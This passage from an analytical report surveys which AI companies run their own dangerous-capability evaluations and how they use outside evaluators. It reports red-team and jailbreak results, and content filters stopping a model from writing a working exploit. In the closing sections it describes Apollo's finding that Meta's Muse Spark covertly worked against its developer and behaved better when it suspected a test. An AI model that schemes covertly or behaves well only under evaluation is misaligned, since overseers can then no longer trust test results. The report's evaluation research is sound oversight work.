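| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Expert virologists average about 22 per cent on the last test, so both newer models beat them. Amazon hadn't reported Nova Premier's score on that test in 2025 but added it in the second report, a small sign that the people doing this work had continued it.

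The studies involving human experts are more informative, and the first produced an uncomfortable result. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, put 120 biology questions to Nova Premier and had three specialists score each answer. Amazon called the scoring blind, which may mean that the specialists couldn't see each other's marks.

The model answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that the specialists had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond", or 61 per cent of that group. Its direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

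Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it helps a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon, beyond what public sources already allow. The study can't show whether Nova Premier does this, because it marked the model's answers but didn't compare people who had the model with people who didn't. Krishna and colleagues call the study exploratory and promise more rigorous ones. They don't describe any change to the model or its filters in response to the 44 answers.

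Product testing had produced much more favorable results for the same model. Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* reported that Nova Premier "comes out on top" in stress tests and red-team exercises. Both results could be correct. A model can resist common tricks better than its rivals and still answer a polite technical question about microbiology, because the question doesn't sound like an attack.

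Nemesys ran a far larger study of Nova 2 Lite, with nearly 800 participants, and found that the model was below the overall threshold but gave people a "meaningful performance uplift" on radiological weapons by improving the scientific and technical parts of their attack plans. Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for those subjects in response. This is the best evidence that Amazon acts on the results of severe-risk testing.

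But Krishna and colleagues give the study only a paragraph. They don't say how large the effect was, who the participants were, or whether a control group worked without the model. They also don't say whether Amazon added the safeguards before the model went on sale. They conclude that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization", which seems to conflict with the radiological finding unless "material" means something much stronger than "meaningful".

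### Tests with the safeguards on

Amazon's own employees did more of the cyber testing. In 2025 its internal cybersecurity teams tried to use Nova Premier to write malware that security software wouldn't detect and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They concluded that the model was safe enough, mainly because it refused or its filters activated when the conversation turned to advanced techniques.

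That is a product red team's answer, because it shows that the safeguards worked against these testers but not what the model could do without them. The same problem affects the hacking puzzles in the report. In one, the model planned a way past a program's restrictions, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the working attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that several other failures also reflect the model's caution, in which case the score understates its ability. Testing a helpful-only version would have helped show whether those failures came from caution or a lack of ability, but the report doesn't mention one.

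The second round was more demanding. Amazon connected Nova 2 Lite to Hack The Box, a training service with realistic networks to attack, and used private challenges so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions. The testers first let the model work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", and judged that the model wouldn't help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws. The report gives few other figures for this exercise, so outsiders can't check this judgement. As far as the acknowledgements show, no outside evaluator reviewed the cyber results in either report.

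To test its models' AI research skills, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks that METR developed. In one task, the model has to repair a damaged language model. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure by reading error messages, but it submitted a version that crashed when scored. Nova 2 Lite also failed after trying to copy in parts of the wrong size. Amazon describes several attempts like these but doesn't publish the scores.

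Amazon also built its own simulations, in which several copies of a model work together or compete on a research task while another AI system invents difficult situations for them. Over 100 rounds, automated judges flagged the behaviour of 32.2 per cent of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4 per cent for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold. The rise seems worth following up, but the Nova 2 Lite report mentions multi-agent stress tests only in its introduction and gives no results from these simulations.

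METR reviewed this part of the work both times. In 2025 it rescored Nova Premier's submissions by hand and agreed that the model couldn't automate research. It also noticed that filters had been running during the simulations and advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them, in case the model was hiding what it could do. In its statement on Nova 2 Lite, METR wrote that information from Amazon had helped to "rule out severe under-elicitation". Amazon may therefore have acted on the advice, but it doesn't say how.

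### How much of the work was Amazon's own

METR based its second conclusion mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon shared, so it was checking tests that Amazon's staff had already run. This is better evidence of an in-house team than a report in which outsiders did all the testing.

The author lists also suggest a stable group. Seven people are listed on the first report and eight on the second, and five are on both. One of the five, Rahul Gupta, also worked on the Chatterbox project, and Dupuy and colleagues give the same team name for Amazon's part of that project. The team therefore tests products as well as severe risks, and some of its members may spend most of their time on products. None of the reports names the team's head or gives its size.

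Biology looks like the weakest part. Amazon says subject specialists helped it build a test of whether models recognise dangerous chemicals from pictures of their structure, but it doesn't say whether these specialists were employees. Nemesys provided the specialists in 2025 and then ran the large study. In its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which companies describe their practices, Amazon says it uses outside experts "where appropriate", including for its threat models and thresholds.

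Amazon's summaries also make the outside reviews sound broader than they were. Both reports state that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. But METR had assessed only one of the three areas, and its statement on Nova 2 Lite makes the much narrower claim that the model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research.

### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon launched Nova 2 as a family of four models, and Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on others as they became generally available. But in July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was phasing out most of the Nova line, including Premier. Amazon had already closed its AGI Lab and was moving resources to a new group, Frontier Model Research. It is unknown whether the Nova Responsible AI team moved too.

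The new group released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Anyone can download, modify and retrain it, which removes much of the protection Amazon had relied on for Nova. Amazon responded to the radiological finding with filters and monitoring, which work only while the company runs the model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so running or retraining it takes expensive hardware, but an attacker could rent that.

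The case for testing Ergo without safeguards is therefore stronger than it was for Nova. In the days after Ergo's release, no evaluation of it under Amazon's framework was publicly known. Amazon may still publish one, since its report on Nova 2 Lite also came out after the model was on sale. But a late report is much less useful for a model with open weights, because Amazon can't recall downloaded copies.

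Amazon could argue that the Seoul promise doesn't cover its models. In June, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Peter DeSantis, who runs the company's AI work, had admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier". The argument is weaker for Ergo, which Amazon (2026) advertises as a "frontier open-weights model". Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of the company's private software tasks, compared with 85.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 55.3 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beats Ergo on several public tests, so an attacker already has an alternative. But Amazon also says that Ergo outperforms every other open-weight model on its private tasks, which makes it harder to argue that Ergo offers an attacker nothing new.

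Amazon has also set itself a public standard. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) appeared less than three months before the launch.

### Microsoft's red team and its own models

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by early 2025 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. Most were applications, assistants and plug-ins, and a minority were models. The team has mainly worked on finding out how Microsoft's products fail.

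That focus made sense while Microsoft's most important products, such as its Copilot assistants, ran mainly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI tests those models for dangerous capabilities before release. Microsoft connects them to customers' email, files and other software, and adds extra filters, so its testers need to know whether a malicious email could trick Copilot into sending somebody a confidential document. They have much less reason to repeat OpenAI's virology tests, so Microsoft could become one of the largest sellers of AI without employing many people who can run such tests.

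Microsoft can't rely on OpenAI in this way for models it trains itself. In August 2025 it began public testing of MAI-1-preview, which it described as its first foundation model trained entirely in-house. Microsoft's framework covers its own most capable models, but it isn't clear whether any MAI model has needed the deeper of the framework's two assessments. It also isn't clear what severe-risk tests the MAI models have had, or who ran them.

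The deeper assessment would need specialists. Microsoft uses four levels of weapons risk, which METR reproduces. A model is a medium risk if it gives some help to someone with a doctorate developing a known weapon. It is a high risk if it gives meaningful help to that person in developing a new kind of weapon, or to someone with an ordinary science education in developing a known one. To tell these levels apart, evaluators would have to know how far people with different training could get on their own.

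The lowest level is less demanding, because Microsoft counts a model as low risk if it gives only public information or "does not respond to queries" about such attacks. Under a literal reading, a model that has dangerous knowledge but always refuses to share it would be rated low risk, just like a model without that knowledge. Microsoft's promise to match the resources of a realistic attacker should prevent this, since an attacker would try to get around the refusals, but the result depends on how testers apply the two clauses together.

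### Nvidia and Nemotron

Besides making chips, Nvidia develops Nemotron, a family of open-weight models. Under Nvidia's framework, a model's risk category depends on what it can do, what it is for and how independently it acts. A customer-service model and a hacking assistant would get different treatment, which is sensible for a company whose models go into many products. This approach suits open-weight models less well, because anyone who downloads one can change its purpose.

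METR finds that Nvidia's framework has conditions for halting development but none for halting a release. That is an odd gap for a developer of open-weight models, since Nvidia loses control of them once they are released. Amazon's framework has conditions for halting a release but not development, and Microsoft's has both.

The clearest recent evidence of Nvidia's safety work concerns the risks its customers face. In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published a classification of the risks that businesses take on when they use open-weight models, along with tests for measuring them. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale then trained Nvidia's Nemotron models further to make them safer in four of those risk areas. In its opening example, an analyst at a defence agency asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks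 how to cause one. The model should answer the first request and refuse the second.

Both companies evidently have people who can design tests, and Scale did some of the training that followed. But this is product safety again, even where it concerns a chemical disaster. It helps an honest business that wants a safe model, but does little to stop someone who downloads Nemotron to cause such a disaster and trains it not to refuse. Scale also sells this kind of work and developed FORTRESS, the benchmark it cites for such requests, so its account is partly an advertisement.

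Nvidia can argue more plausibly than Amazon that its models are too weak to matter. In Amazon's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a public programming test, while Amazon's Ergo solved 74.2 per cent. Amazon may not have got the best performance from a rival's model, but an independent leaderboard for office automation shows a similar gap, with Nemotron scoring 3 and Ergo 70.

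Coding scores are a poor guide to a model's ability in biology. Like Nemotron, Amazon's Nova models weren't at the frontier, as Amazon acknowledged, but two of them still beat expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Nvidia would need to run at least the tests that are easiest to run to know whether Nemotron can do the same. It is not established whether Nvidia has done so or published the results.

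### The four signs of a team

The table covers the four signs of a working evaluation team for each company. "Documented" means that published results or named people support the sign, "stated" means that the company claims it without showing evidence, and "unknown" means that neither is established.

| Sign | Amazon | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named team with a leader | Documented: Nova Responsible AI. Unknown: its leader, its size and its future after Nova | Documented: AI Red Team, mainly for products. Unknown: a team for severe risks | Stated: "separate teams" for risk, unnamed |
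| Tests beyond public benchmarks | Documented: hacking exercises, agent simulations, a study with nearly 800 people (run by Nemesys) | Stated: deeper assessments of frontier models. Unknown: results | Documented: tests of business risks, with Microsoft. Unknown: tests for severe risks |
| Reports that recur | Documented: Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Unknown: Ergo | Unknown for MAI models | Unknown for Nemotron models |
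| A say in release decisions | Documented: added safeguards after the radiological result. Unknown: any delay | Stated: executives make the final decision | Stated: risk teams can "intervene" |

Stelling and colleagues rated the three companies' frameworks almost equally overall, so the scores don't reflect these differences. Microsoft scored 25 per cent on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, because its framework mentions a related role, while Amazon and Nvidia got no credit. Amazon has the most evidence of testing, but its framework includes no such executive, so a reader who relied on the frameworks would rank the three companies wrongly.

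Regulators may know more than the public about who tests these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, among the companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice by December 2025. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Nvidia could answer part of the question by saying whether the internal safety team it promised the White House is new.

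## What did the smaller and non-American signatories build?

Two of these twelve companies, Naver and Z.ai, have set up named AI safety teams, but neither describes testing for severe risks as the team's main job. Naver created its team a few months before it replaced its safety framework with one that doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. Z.ai has not published a safety framework. Cohere publishes safety tests, mostly of problems that worry its business customers. For the other nine, it is unclear who, if anyone, runs dangerous capability evaluations.

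| Company | Framework for severe risks | Safety staff | Tests for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 2024, replaced in 2026 by one about services | AI Safety Center, size not given | None in its two model reports |
| Cohere | 2025, mainly about business risks | Unclear | Unclear |
| G42 | 2025 | Governance board of four | Unclear |
| Magic | 2024 | Its engineering team | Unclear |
| Z.ai | None | Safety Center, ten or more | Apparently one, on deception and autonomy |
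| Mistral | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | Unclear | Unclear |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

### Naver's new team and narrower framework

Naver, the South Korean search company, had people assigned to AI safety before the Seoul summit. In January 2024 it created a Future AI Center that reported directly to its chief executive. The Asia Business Daily described the centre's head, Ha Jung-woo, as overseeing AI strategy with a team of about 100. That figure probably includes people who didn't work on safety, because Ha also ran an AI innovation centre in Naver's cloud business, and the new centre was also responsible for advancing the technology and writing ethics policies.

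In its first framework, Naver (2024) defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species" and aimed to evaluate frontier models for it every three months. The framework lasted about two years, so this schedule would have given a testing team roughly eight rounds of tests to run.

Naver's model reports from 2025 and 2026 show no sign of tests for loss of control. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) compares the model with rivals on Korean exams, Korean culture and following instructions, and warns in its conclusion that the model may still produce toxic or biased text. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) evaluates the model on Korean and English, images, video, and tasks that involve using tools. Naver may have tested for loss of control and kept the results private, but most companies would put such results in a model report.

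In March 2026 Naver set up the AI Safety Center, which it calls a dedicated organisation for AI safety. The centre is part of the chief corporate responsibility officer's department. It guides the teams that build Naver's services, and the board makes the final decisions. The new centre is better evidence of permanent staff than the Future AI Center, which Naver described in 2024 mainly as a place for different teams to discuss risks.

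But the new centre has a different job. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published that July, sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the wider market for AI services) and what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or fair treatment). A biological attack would presumably count as a threat to the public's physical safety, but nothing in the document calls for measuring whether a model could assist one, and the quarterly tests are gone. Naver's safety evaluations now check whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate answers.

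Naver has a reasonable explanation. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, said the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people. A service such as a shopping assistant is far more likely to mislead customers than to help a terrorist. Some of the models also come from other companies, whose own evaluators may have tested them.

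The approach works less well for models that Naver gives away, such as HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, because people who download a model don't use it through a Naver service. The framework says that the AI Safety Center looks after safety "from the model to the service", so the centre could test such a model before release. But the detailed procedures all start from a service, and they require a pre-launch impact assessment only for services in high-risk fields that could seriously affect people.

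Naver improved its staffing and narrowed its framework in the same year. Judged only by whether it had a safety team, the company made progress, but outsiders had less evidence than in 2024 of an in-house evaluation team that tests for severe risks.

### Cohere, G42 and Magic

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses, and its framework assumes that harm would happen in the workplace. Cohere (2025) rates each harm by likelihood and severity. It rates the use of its models to write malware as unlikely, because employers usually control what staff do with company systems, but says the damage could be very high. It rates unfair summaries of job applications as high in both likelihood and severity.

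The company's tests follow the same priorities. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its main models, describes enterprise safety tests that measured whether the model obeyed a customer's choice between a stricter and a looser safety setting, without refusing harmless requests, and whether it treated people differently depending on their demographic group. Some of the questions came from red-teaming an earlier model, so Cohere evidently has people who can design safety tests, whether employees or contractors. Testing whether a model follows its safety settings doesn't show what it could do for an attacker who got past them.

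Cohere commissions independent penetration tests before significant releases. These check the security of the model and the software packaged with it, so the testers don't need to know virology.

The framework's risk assessment depends on who uses the model. Cohere acknowledges that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. Its website now advertises Command A+, its most powerful model, as "available open-source". People who download that model at home have no employer monitoring their use, so the low rating for malware doesn't apply to them. Cohere would need to reassess the risk for an open release, and it is unclear whether it has.

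G42 and Magic are harder to judge. Their frameworks postpone the most demanding tests until a simpler one gives cause for concern, so either company could keep its promises without having produced a test report. Publishing one of the annual external audits it promised would help show whether G42 has testers, because an auditor would have to ask who carries out the framework.

### Z.ai has staff without a framework

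Z.ai has hired safety staff but published no safety document, and the ten or more technical employees in its Safety Center mostly work on product safety. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Z.ai also claimed every kind of emergency preparation on the list. It said that it had held a live drill in the past year, had a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. These preparations require staff, though ordinary operations engineers could do some of the work.

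One answer, apparently Z.ai's, goes beyond product safety. Before releasing its current model, the company trained it further on potentially dangerous tasks to see how capable it might become. OpenAI had not done this for its latest model. So at least one person at Z.ai may know how to do a demanding form of elicitation. But the training covered only deception and autonomy, not biology or cyberattacks, and the answer included no results. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment.

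Z.ai also said its policy requires it to tell a regulator if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai has not published the limit, although setting out such limits is part of the purpose of a safety framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would trigger a report, or whether the Safety Center runs the tests that could produce such a result.

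The survey also asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping much more advanced AI under control. Z.ai said it had one but hadn't published it, because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were uncertain. Those are better reasons to revise a plan often than to keep it private. Naver, for example, called its first framework a beta version, and xAI started with a draft.

There is some evidence that the Safety Center hasn't finished even the work it describes. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Korean developer of a rival model, covers tests of several systems with 224 adversarial prompts, most of them conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages. Attacks on models answering without extended reasoning succeeded at these rates.

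| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 66.1% |

The ranking deserves some suspicion because the developer wrote the prompts itself and its own new model came out best. The prompts were also in Korean, which is unlikely to be Z.ai's priority. The developer seems to have tested the models directly, without the filters that Z.ai puts around its own service. If so, the results would be unfair to the Safety Center as a judgement of Z.ai's product, but they fairly show what people get if they run the model themselves.

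### What Chinese rules ask companies to test

Chinese regulation helps explain Z.ai's choice of work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules from August 2023 that cover AI services able to influence public opinion. Before launch, providers must register their models and pass a security assessment by showing that a model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025, officially only a recommendation, turns these goals into tests across 31 categories of risk.

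A Chinese developer therefore needs people who can test for forbidden or discriminatory content before it can launch a public service. It has no comparable need for people who can test whether a model would help make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly address harmful content and security, and they recommend that regulators start requiring evaluations of catastrophic risks.

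Chinese officials have acknowledged those risks in a 2024 framework, updated in 2025, that lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the dangers of AI. Companies don't have to follow it. A government-affiliated research institute has also done some testing of this kind. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to what a dangerous capability evaluation measures.

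The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's grade to Chinese regulation and called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That is harsh on a company that reports emergency drills and a test for autonomy, but fair about its missing framework. Z.ai promised more in Seoul than Chinese law requires, so following the law is not enough to keep that promise.

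MiniMax and 01.AI are subject to the same rules whenever they offer a public service in China, so both presumably needed staff or a contractor to test content. It is unclear whether either has tested for anything more severe.

### The companies without a framework elsewhere

Outside China, Mistral is the most important signatory without a framework. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026, with an F in every domain except information sharing. The institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If that is right, their attitude may explain why Mistral has neither a framework nor a visible testing team.

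Mistral has publicly defended itself by saying that customers should choose their own safety controls. That doesn't explain why it hasn't published a framework, because a company can leave those choices to customers and still tell them what its model is capable of. Mistral may have a private document. It has signed the European Union's code of practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues note, requires companies with the riskiest models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

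METR credits IBM and Samsung only with related documents. Both companies are large enough to afford evaluators, so lack of money is not a good excuse. The Technology Innovation Institute's small size is less of an excuse than it seems, because anyone can download its models.

### The defence that a model is not at the frontier

Most of these companies could argue that the Seoul commitments require little testing from them, because the commitments cover only models that match or beat the most advanced ones. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think is a good test of this argument, since Naver compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time. In the tests, each model acted as a customer service agent while another AI system played the customer.

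| Task | Naver's model | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Retail | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Telecoms | 65.1 | 80.9 |

When the researchers used a different AI system as the customer, Naver's model beat GPT-5.1 on the telecoms task, 92.3 to 81.2, but still scored lower on the other two. They concluded that it performs worse than GPT-5.1 overall. On a literal reading of the Seoul definition, the model was therefore not at the frontier, and the commitments did not require Naver to test it for severe risks.

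Naver made a bolder claim in an August 2024 blog post, which called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and, in the same sentence, a "hyper-scale" one (Naver, 2024). Its framework at the time treated these as different categories. It set a three-month testing schedule for frontier systems and none for hyper-scale systems, so the label decided whether anyone had to test the model. Cohere also used "frontier model" in the title of its framework. Companies like to use the term in their publicity, but they would have a reason to avoid it when it required them to run tests.

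The definition is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, since two of Amazon's Nova models outperformed expert virologists on laboratory problems without being at the frontier.

Downloadable weights make the problem worse, because a company can't recall copies on other people's computers or add filters to them. Those copies may also become more capable as people connect them to better tools or train them further. Naver's 32-billion-parameter model can run on a single powerful workstation, so cost would stop few attackers. The company has to make its judgement before release, and that judgement may have to hold for years.

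Developers can reply, often correctly, that a weak open model adds no danger if a stronger one is already free to download, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker one. This holds only if the stronger model is as easy to run and to strip of its safeguards, and if somebody has tested it. If each developer points to another company's model and none tests its own, nobody learns how dangerous the best free model is.

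This suggests a smaller duty than OpenAI's or Meta's. A company whose models trail the leaders probably doesn't need its own virologists or a trial with hundreds of participants. Before it releases weights, though, it could run the existing question sets on biology and hacking, test the model with its refusals removed, and get outside help if the scores are worrying. A few employees who know the subject could do that, and Naver, Cohere and Mistral can all afford to hire them.

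The defence for not having an evaluation team is strongest for companies that have stopped competing to build frontier models. Inflection had largely stopped before it signed. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI tools to businesses. 01.AI signed in February 2025, about a month after its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop training the largest models. It would be unfair to count either as a company that built frontier models and neglected to hire people to test them.

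## Can outside evaluators replace employees?

Outside evaluators can replace many of the people who write and run tests, but a company still needs employees to check the results and act on them. For Meta's Muse Spark, outside organisations supplied much of the expertise and one of the most worrying findings, but Meta's staff had to work out whether that finding undermined their other tests. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a faulty test at one of those outside firms had let the model break into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had used the same firm and had the same problem, which Anthropic's employees seem to have noticed first.

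The three arguments for relying on outsiders are all partly true: specialists are scarce, shared tests are cheaper, and outsiders are more independent. But a company could accept all three and still need a few testers of its own.

### Scarce specialists and shared tests

Even the leading developers can't hire everyone they need. Anthropic, which has a well-established testing programme, wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone. Meta has far more money than most of the late adopters but still used four outside firms for its biology work. A smaller company would find it even harder to recruit a virologist.

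The shortage affects outside evaluators too. SecureBio has worked with OpenAI, Meta and xAI, while Apollo Research and Irregular have both worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The European Union's code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, excuses a company that can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, so its drafters evidently expected some companies to fail. If the other late adopters all relied on outsiders, they would compete with the leading developers for the same few specialists. Most would probably have to wait, since evaluators have good reason to test the most capable models first.

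Companies probably save money by sharing an outside evaluator's tests, although prices are hard to find. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes running thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. Few companies release models often enough to justify building the capacity to do this themselves.

Outsiders who test many developers' models can also tell when a result is unusual. Apollo reported that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had tested before. Meta couldn't have made that comparison, because it can't see the full reasoning of its competitors' models.

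But a fault in a shared test can affect every customer, as it did at Irregular. Models may also learn to recognise well-known tests and the people who write them, because developers train models on internet text that includes researchers' discussions of both. Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning while taking Apollo's tests. A company that writes some private tests has a little protection against both problems, but it needs somebody to write them.

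### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

How independent an outside evaluator is depends on the arrangement. The table compares four common ones.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm (Irregular) | The developer | The firm, with customers' advice on which risks matter | The firm has published a summary of its work for Meta |
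| Non-profit (METR) | Mainly donors | METR, within the access it gets | METR, though OpenAI must approve anything from before release |
| Government institute (AI Security Institute) | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute, though Anthropic may first review and redact |
| Contract testers (Google DeepMind's) | The developer | The testers choose their own methods | Google DeepMind's staff write the report |

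The argument that outside evaluators are more independent than employees is weakest when the developer pays for the evaluation. A firm may lose its next contract if its findings embarrass the developer, so it has a reason to soften them. A government institute doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on developers for access to models before release.

Publication terms matter as much as money. According to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, OpenAI let evaluators freely publish their tests of the released version of GPT-5 once it was on sale. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the confidential period before that, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its own model report. OpenAI therefore had the most control over the findings that came early enough to affect the launch. It did let METR publish its full report.

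Google DeepMind keeps more of the work in-house. It pays its outside testers but doesn't name them individually, and its own experts rate how serious each result is. These testers produce results for an evaluation team to assess, so a company without a team couldn't use them in the same way.

Two late adopters offered outside evaluators generous terms. xAI told the institute that it had given evaluators a helpful-only version of its model, for more than five weeks in the longest case. That is longer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported, but xAI didn't identify the evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they found. Z.ai said that evaluators could publish without its approval after release. It said the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a government ministry, had tested for "general safety issues". But by the following summer, Z.ai was reporting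 that it had commissioned no outside safety tests of its newer model.

### What outsiders did for Muse Spark

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, Meta's previous flagship model. Four months later, Meta was drawing on at least nine outside organisations, though in some cases it may only have used a test the organisation had already written.

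| Organisation | What it supplied | Who drew the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests for covert misbehaviour and for awareness of being tested | Apollo, with a follow-up by Meta |
| Irregular | Two private sets of hacking challenges | Irregular and Meta, separately |
| SecureBio | Biology questions, DNA-design tasks and advice | Meta |
| Faculty | Help in writing 44 weapons tasks | Meta |
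| Deloitte, Frontier Design | Advice on the biology work | Meta |
| Charlemagne Labs | An analysis of scams and a test of persuasion | Meta |
| Gray Swan | A test of whether hidden instructions can hijack the model | Gray Swan compared the models |
| Scale AI | FORTRESS, a test of resistance to harmful requests | Meta |

Most of the outsiders supplied questions or advice and left Meta to decide what the answers meant. Irregular went further in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, concluding that the model "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". Meta had reached the same view, but Irregular's conclusion carries some weight because it used challenges that Meta hadn't written. However, Irregular announced in the same post that it had just started working with Meta, so it had a commercial reason not to disagree. Nothing suggests that this changed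 the result, but Irregular published few figures that would let a reader check. It did report that the model had solved four of the six hardest single-skill challenges at least once.

Scale AI's independence is more questionable, because Meta owns a large stake in it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* nevertheless lists Scale's FORTRESS as a "third-party" benchmark. The stake probably didn't distort this score, since other companies can also use FORTRESS and the result was unflattering. Muse Spark resisted harmful requests less well than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and better only than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ownership would matter much more if Scale were advising Meta on whether a model was safe to release.

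### When the model recognised the tests

Apollo tested whether Muse Spark would secretly work against its developer's intentions. It found that the model did so at a limited rate in realistic settings, but much more often when given a strong incentive to pursue a goal and conditions that made covert action easy.

Muse Spark also identified many of the scenarios as "alignment tests" and sometimes reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. This is a serious problem for evaluators, because a model that behaves well only when it identifies a scenario as a test could pass every test and then act differently in use.

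Apollo's finding covered only its own tests, so Meta investigated whether the same thing had happened in Meta's alignment tests. It used an AI classifier to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it was being tested. The classifier found them in an average of 17.6 per cent of runs on public tests, compared with 1.0 per cent on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly. Meta suggested that the model's training data had included information about the public tests, or that the internal tests were more realistic.

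The staff then compared the runs in which Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion with those in which it didn't, and found a statistically significant difference on three tests.

| Test | Suspicious runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly declining to answer when information is missing | 82% | 57% |
| Inventing the contents of missing images | 14% | 32% |
| Following the right instructions when they conflict | 87% | 82% |

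Each time, the model behaved better when it suspected a test, which is the pattern an evaluator would worry about. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because an obvious trick question might both look like a test and be easier to answer correctly. Meta called the analysis preliminary for reasons like this.

Meta reported an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. That figure is accurate but makes the result look better than it was. Only ten of the twenty were in the comparison, apparently because the model showed no awareness in the others. Some of those ten had so few suspicious runs that they were unlikely to show an effect. In Meta's test for flattery, for instance, the model voiced suspicion in only 3 of 1,319 runs. Of the five tests with at least 100 suspicious runs, three showed a difference.

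The other two of those five tested for deception, and Muse Spark was most suspicious of them. It rarely deceived anyone on either, whether or not it suspected a test. Meta also found no sign that the model recognized its dangerous capability evaluations as tests, and concluded that the launch decision could stand. That conclusion depends on the model writing down its suspicions, which Meta acknowledged it might not do.

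To do this work, Meta's staff needed the model's full reasoning on every test, including the sensitive biology ones, and an understanding of how each test worked. An outside firm with the same material could have done the statistics, and might have been less tempted to report 3 of 20. But Meta would have had to hand everything over and wait, and someone at Meta would still have had to judge whether the firm's answer justified a launch. A company with no evaluators could not have found out whether Apollo's warning mattered.

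### One supplier, several customers

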